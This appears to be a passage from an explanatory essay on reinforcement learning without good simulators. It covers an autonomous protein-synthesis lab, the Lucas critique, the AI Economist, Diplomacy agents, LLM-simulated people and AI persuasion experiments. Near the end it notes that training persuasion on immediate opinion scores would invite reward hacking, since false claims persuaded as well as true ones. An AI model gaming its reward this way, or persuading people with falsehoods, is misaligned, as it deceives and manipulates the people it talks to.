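An automated laboratory runs the actual experiment instead of relying on the surrogate. It can offer three of the four properties in section 1, but not cheap steps. Its measurements come from the real process, each new sample is a fresh start, and an instrument can often compute the score.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 chose the ingredients, and a program checked that the laboratory could carry out each design. Robots then mixed 20-microlitre samples in plastic plates with 384 wells. The test protein glows, so an instrument could measure how much of it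 each sample produced.

Over six months, the laboratory tested 36,000 different mixes, or about 200 a day, and made almost 150,000 measurements. The samples add up to about three litres, which would cost about $5,000 at the price of the best earlier recipe, not counting plates, instruments or staff. The table compares that recipe with three of the new ones.

| Recipe | Cost per gram of protein, in tubes | Yield in tubes (g/L) | Yield in small wells (g/L) |
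|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier recipe | $698 | 2.39 ± 0.28 | about 0.25 |
| Cheapest new recipe | $422 | 3.04 ± 0.30 | 0.29 ± 0.01 |
| Most balanced new recipe | $430 | 3.04 ± 0.18 | 0.72 ± 0.38 |
| New recipe with the highest yield in wells | $466 | 2.77 ± 0.19 | 0.78 ± 0.58 |

The cheapest recipe reduced the cost by 40% and increased the yield by 27%. Unlike the scores in the molecule experiments, these figures are measurements of mixes that the laboratory made.

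The small wells still didn't perfectly reproduce conditions in the larger tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. Of the six new recipes that Smith and colleagues list, the one with the lowest cost in tubes had the lowest yield in wells. They found it because they retested a varied group of promising recipes in tubes. Retesting also guards against the optimizer's curse, which affects noisy measurements as well as models. In some early plates, samples of the same mix varied by more than 40%. The staff changed several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and typical variation fell to 17%.

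### How much of the gain came from GPT-5?

*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) cautions against giving the AI all the credit, and the cost breakdown supports this. In the earlier recipe, the cell contents and the DNA that encodes the protein made up over 90% of the cost. Ginkgo's staff wrote a new laboratory protocol that used less of both in every sample. The cost per litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,280. The other ingredients in the earlier recipe together cost less than $170 a litre, so more than half of the saving must have come from using less DNA and cell contents.

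GPT-5's choice of the other ingredients reduced their cost and probably accounts for much of the higher yield. But halfway through the project, the staff also improved the DNA and their preparation of the cell contents, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the earlier recipe. Performance then jumped, and we can't tell from the results how much each change contributed.

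The recipe may also be less useful for other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixes on twelve, and only six reached a yield high enough to see with a standard laboratory stain.

GPT-5 used the results of each round to propose the next mixes. This is trial and error, but not reinforcement learning in the sense used here, because the paper describes a search for a good recipe rather than training that changes a policy. Smith and colleagues say only that the laboratory produced enough data to support reinforcement learning.

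### Two hundred trials a day

At 200 trials a day, the laboratory would need about 600 years to run as many trials as AlphaZero played games of chess. Running one trial for each of the 100,000 steps EfficientZero used to learn an Atari game would take 500 days, which is conceivable.

More robots could increase the number of trials in each round but wouldn't shorten the reaction, which usually took 20 hours. A laboratory that waited for each round's results before starting the next could complete at most about 440 rounds a year. AlphaZero, by comparison, updated its network 700,000 times during training. A method for this laboratory therefore has to learn a great deal from each round, however many wells the laboratory can fill.

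GPT-5 needed only six rounds, partly because it had already learned a lot of biochemistry from text. It designed the whole first round without any experimental results. Before it was given the paper on the earlier recipe, it suggested several of the inexpensive ingredients that had helped keep that recipe's cost low. Without such knowledge, the search would be hopeless, because twenty ingredients at five possible concentrations each allow about 95 trillion mixes, and testing them all at 200 a day would take over a billion years.

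However, Smith and colleagues compare their results with a published recipe, not with another method of choosing mixes in the same laboratory, so the size of GPT-5's advantage over other methods is unknown. Standard statistical methods for designing experiments also avoid testing every combination, and might have found similar recipes in the same number of trials.

Prior knowledge saves the most trials where it already predicts the effects of actions. For TCV, the equations were good enough that the policy needed no practice on the real machine, only data from earlier experiments to set up the simulator. Improving a recipe is also a favourable case, because the ingredients are familiar, each trial is a single decision, and the result is easy to measure. Predicting the effects of gene changes is easier when biologists have already made similar changes in another type of cell. Current models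 help much less with an unfamiliar cell type, so the laboratory would have to learn most of what it needs from its own experiments.

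## Can the method reach economies and social life?

People change their behaviour when the rules change, whereas the equations for a plasma stay the same whatever rule its controller follows. If a government gives firms a tax credit for buying machines whenever the economy slows, some firms will wait for the next slowdown to buy them. Records of how people behaved before a new rule can therefore be a poor guide to what they will do under it.

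### The Lucas critique

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the statistical models of the time could forecast the economy well in the short run and still be useless for predicting the effects of a new economic rule.

One of his examples concerns inflation and output. A business that sees the price of its product rise can't tell at first whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising. It therefore produces more whenever its price is higher than it expected. For the whole economy, in simplified notation,

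$$\text{output} = \text{normal output} + k\,(\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

Suppose $k$ is 0.5 and businesses expect inflation of 2%. In years when inflation happens to be 4%, output is 1% above normal, and in years when it is 0%, output is 1% below. An analyst who fits a line to these years will find that each extra point of inflation adds half a percent to output. The government then adopts permanent inflation of 6%, expecting output to stay 2% above normal. Once businesses expect 6%, output returns to normal, but inflation stays at 6%.

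A reinforcement learner trained in a world model fitted to those years would make the same mistake and choose the highest inflation it could. This resembles the model exploitation in section 5, where the model was wrong about a world that stayed the same. But here the fitted line was right until the government acted on it, so more data from the same years wouldn't have helped.

Repeated surprises don't solve the problem either, because $k$ also depends on how the government behaves. In Lucas's model, if general inflation and changes in a product's own market are equally variable, businesses attribute half of an unexpected price rise to their own market. If erratic government decisions triple the variance of general inflation, that share falls to a quarter, and each surprise has half its former effect.

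Lucas's tax-credit example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a \$100 machine loses 15% of its value in a year and the firm's cost of capital is 14%. Ignoring taxes on profit, owning the machine for a year costs \$114 − \$85 = \$29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the prices of both new and used machines by 10%, so the annual cost also falls by 10%, or \$2.90.

Now suppose the credit is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one. In the credit year, a firm pays \$90 for a machine that will be worth \$85 the next year, when new machines cost \$100 again. The yearly cost is \$17.60, compared with \$30.70 in the other years, because the credit may return and reduce the machine's resale value. Switching the credit on lowers the cost by \$13.10, about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit does. Investment in the model changes by the same multiple, so forecasting as if every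 credit were permanent would greatly underestimate the change. Lucas thought the real multiple was probably somewhat smaller, since firms take time to adjust.

In his view, if a government announces a stable rule that people understand, economists can still try to predict how those people would respond, given what they want. A simulator for economic rules therefore has to include people who make choices.

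### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, built a simulator of this kind. Four or ten simulated workers move around a map, collecting materials, trading them and building houses to earn income. They differ in skill, and every action costs effort. Each worker is a reinforcement learner that tries to maximise its utility, a measure of how well off it is:

$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - L$$

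Here $C$ is the worker's money and $L$ is its total labour. The number $\eta$ sets how quickly extra money loses value as the worker gets richer.

Another reinforcement learner, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each simulated year, and the workers share the revenue equally. An episode lasts ten years of 100 steps each. The planner's reward is a measure of social welfare. One version averages the workers' utilities, giving more weight to low-income workers, and another multiplies equality by productivity.

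The two kinds of learner can easily disrupt each other, since every change in taxes also changes the workers' rewards. Inexperienced workers who face high taxes and the full penalty for effort may also stop exploring. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the penalty for effort, then introduced taxes that were nearly random at first. The workers learned to respond to many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise them, much as domain randomisation prepares a robot for many kinds of floor.

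In a simple economy where everyone makes one decision, the planner found nearly the same taxes as economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is known to be optimal there. In a larger world with four workers, it beat the Saez formula by 8% on weighted average utility and by 12% on equality times productivity, even though the workers had learned to act strategically to reduce their tax bills.

The project's test on people was less decisive. The first version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported an online experiment in which a learned tax schedule balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez schedule and did better on the income-weighted measure of welfare. The participants played a short game, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to years of such taxes on their own wages.

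### What the simulated workers can't do

Zheng and colleagues claim that their framework escapes the Lucas critique because the workers adapt to every new tax schedule. That is true inside the simulator, but real people have more ways to adapt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the planner's advantage depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people responding only in ways the simulator allows. A simulated worker can't emigrate, hide income or vote the government out. If high earners can leave, the schedule that raises the most revenue in the simulator may raise less in reality.

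The workers' goals are also assumptions. Engineers can measure a motor's delay within minutes, as they did for ANYmal, but the utility formula leaves out much of what people care about, such as status, fairness and family. Lee's point that engineers have to know which details of a rocket matter before they can simulate it applies even more strongly to people.

Zheng and colleagues themselves warn against applying their conclusions to any real economy. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls itself a proof of concept and doesn't endorse using its learned rules in government. In Jiang's terms from section 1, the AI Economist is closer to a vibe simulator, which is used to develop a method, than to a digital twin.

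*Deep mechanism design* discusses how a planner might encourage cooperation over a shared resource such as a fishery. Everyone may limit their catch, or everyone may overfish, and either pattern can be stable because nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. A simulator with the right rules and goals can therefore still predict the wrong behaviour. The board game Diplomacy allows a direct test of this problem because its rules are exact.

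### Diplomacy: exact rules and unfamiliar conventions

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the supporting order matches the attack exactly. Players usually need allies to make progress, although only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

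*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, without human games or hand-designed rewards. A program applied Diplomacy's rules exactly, so the simulator was perfect in the same sense as a chess simulator.

DORA was first tested on a two-player version of Diplomacy with the same map and rules. It averaged 78% over 26 games against leading human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. Its play was superhuman, but an agent trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of their games.

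The table shows how one agent scored against six copies of another. With seven players, an agent as good as the others should score about 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games.

| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |

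DORA did slightly worse than average among human-like players, while SearchBot did very badly among copies of DORA. Even two DORA agents whose training differed only in the random starting point couldn't play well with each other.

Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each run settled on its own conventions. If two players want to attack a third, for example, they have to agree which of them will attack and which will support. Either arrangement works as long as both players expect the same one. Driving on the left or the right is a similar choice. A perfect simulator of cars and roads could train agents to drive safely on either side, but they couldn't learn from it which side people use in Japan.

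Von Neumann's theorem (section 2) removes this difficulty in two-player zero-sum games, but it doesn't cover games in which seven players need allies. More computing power wouldn't necessarily help, since self-play might just make the agents better at following the wrong conventions.

### Staying close to human play

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the remedy is to keep self-play close to human behaviour. The agent, Diplodocus, starts with a policy $\tau$ that imitates people. When it plans, it assumes that each player $i$ tries to maximise

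$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i\right]$$

The first term is the player's expected score, and the second is a penalty for departing from human play. Dreamer 4 uses the same kind of penalty to keep its policy near situations its world model can predict. In Diplomacy the dynamics are exact, and the penalty instead helps the agent predict the other players. Diplodocus assumes a range of values for $\lambda$ when predicting the other players and uses a low value for its own moves, so it plays to win while expecting the others to play more like people.

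Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew an agent was present but not which player it was. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA ranked 32nd with 13%.

The researchers conclude that Diplodocus plays at least at expert level among the people who took part. They don't claim that it is better than the best human players, because the margins of error were about 4 percentage points. A simpler agent, trained to play its best against an imitation of people, scored 23%, which isn't clearly worse. The gap between all three and DORA is less likely to be due to chance.

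The difference depended on records of human play. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, had already trained an agent to imitate human players, using more than 150,000 of their games. No one has 150,000 records of comparable countries trying different tax systems. The Diplomacy experiments also leave out negotiation in words. Bakhtin and colleagues note that an agent trained from scratch to cooperate by exchanging messages would almost certainly not invent English.

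### Can language models stand in for people?

A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about how people think and behave, so it might supply the human conventions that self-play lacks. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model can imitate particular people. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments.

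The researchers then gave a language model information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often the simulations matched people's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| Basis for the prediction | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
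| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't always give the same answer twice, so 79.5% is a more sensible standard than 100%. The interviews clearly helped, while demographic details barely improved on guessing the most common answer.

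The interviews and surveys didn't help with the economic games, in which people decided whether to share, trust or cooperate. The average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographic details, compared with 0.21 when people's own earlier choices were used as the prediction. The simulated people also chose the option that earned them the most money more often than real people did, and training on other participants' choices didn't correct this.

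The games matter more than the survey for economic rules because the games test how people respond to incentives. A planner could easily exploit simulated people who care too much about money. In an invented example, a friendly letter raises attendance at a job centre's course by 4 percentage points, and a small payment raises it by 3. If the simulated people respond correctly to the letter but the payment raises their attendance by 8 points, the planner will choose the payment, although the letter works better on real people. Section 5 defines model exploitation as this kind of reversed ranking.

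The evidence on predicting experiments is mixed. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulations correctly predicted the results of new experiments, and other work in which they didn't. In their own study, simulated people based only on demographic details exaggerated the effects of the five experiments. Using the interviews and surveys removed about 46% of the exaggeration, with a plausible range of 27% to 73%.

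Simulated people may be more useful for testing agents than for training them. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) uses them to evaluate AI interviewers on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and the use of AI at work. Each topic has 30 simulated participants, whose behavioural traits match estimates based on real people's self-descriptions. This makes the group more realistic, but an interviewer trained on it for thousands of rounds might still learn habits that please simulated participants but annoy real ones. Park and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because their simulated people answered fixed questions and no agent was learning to influence them.

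### Persuasion without a simulator

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can surpass people in a social task. In its first three studies, people rated how far they agreed with a British political proposal, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted opinions further than every group of human persuaders. On a 100-point scale, they beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6.

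The AI still led elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had voted on the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Many of them later practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. None of the 275 human persuaders beat the AI average by more than chance would explain.

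A fourth study measured behaviour by letting people donate part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with an unrelated conversation, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

The AI persuaders were general language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed them in writing to persuade with information, and report no training for persuasion and no simulated listeners. Developers use reinforcement learning to build such models, but the study doesn't show how much it contributed to this skill. The result is a counterexample to the idea that superhuman performance in a social task requires a simulator of people, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can achieve that performance through practice at the task.

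The models' main advantage seems to have been speed. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Speed is a real advantage, as it was for Ace's reaction time in section 7, but it doesn't show whether the AI chooses its arguments better than an expert does.

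Earlier studies support the same conclusion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes large experiments in which the amount of factual content mattered more than tailoring messages to each person, though another study found a clear benefit from tailoring. If persuasion depends mostly on information, a persuader doesn't need an accurate model of each listener, which would explain how a general language model can succeed without one.

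### Fourteen minutes or ten years

Persuasion by text shares several properties that made games suitable for reinforcement learning. The political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, each started afresh with a new listener, and a short questionnaire provided the score. A million conversations, run 10,000 at a time, would take about a day. Recruiting and paying the listeners would be expensive, but the training wouldn't need a simulator. Hackenburg and colleagues withhold most of their transcripts partly because someone could use them, together with the recorded changes in opinion, to train more persuasive models.

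But the quick score would be a poor guide to lasting influence. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about 4.5 months later.

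An immediate score would also encourage reward hacking, because false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Waiting for a better score would make training very slow. A learner that waited ten months after each round could complete only six rounds in five years, no matter how many conversations each round included.

The Lucas critique applies to persuasion too. The researchers didn't tell people whether they were talking to an AI, and people may become more wary as conversations with AI become common. Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies haven't found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive, but a label on one message is a much smaller change than years of experience with AI persuaders.

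Economic rules often take years to show their full effects, and a government can't return its economy to the same starting point to test a different rule. Even if 200 countries each tested a new tax system every ten years, a million trials would take 50,000 years. The trials wouldn't be comparable either, since countries differ and people remember earlier reforms. A simulator could supply the missing trials, but economists would need evidence from real reforms to check whether the simulated people respond as real people do.
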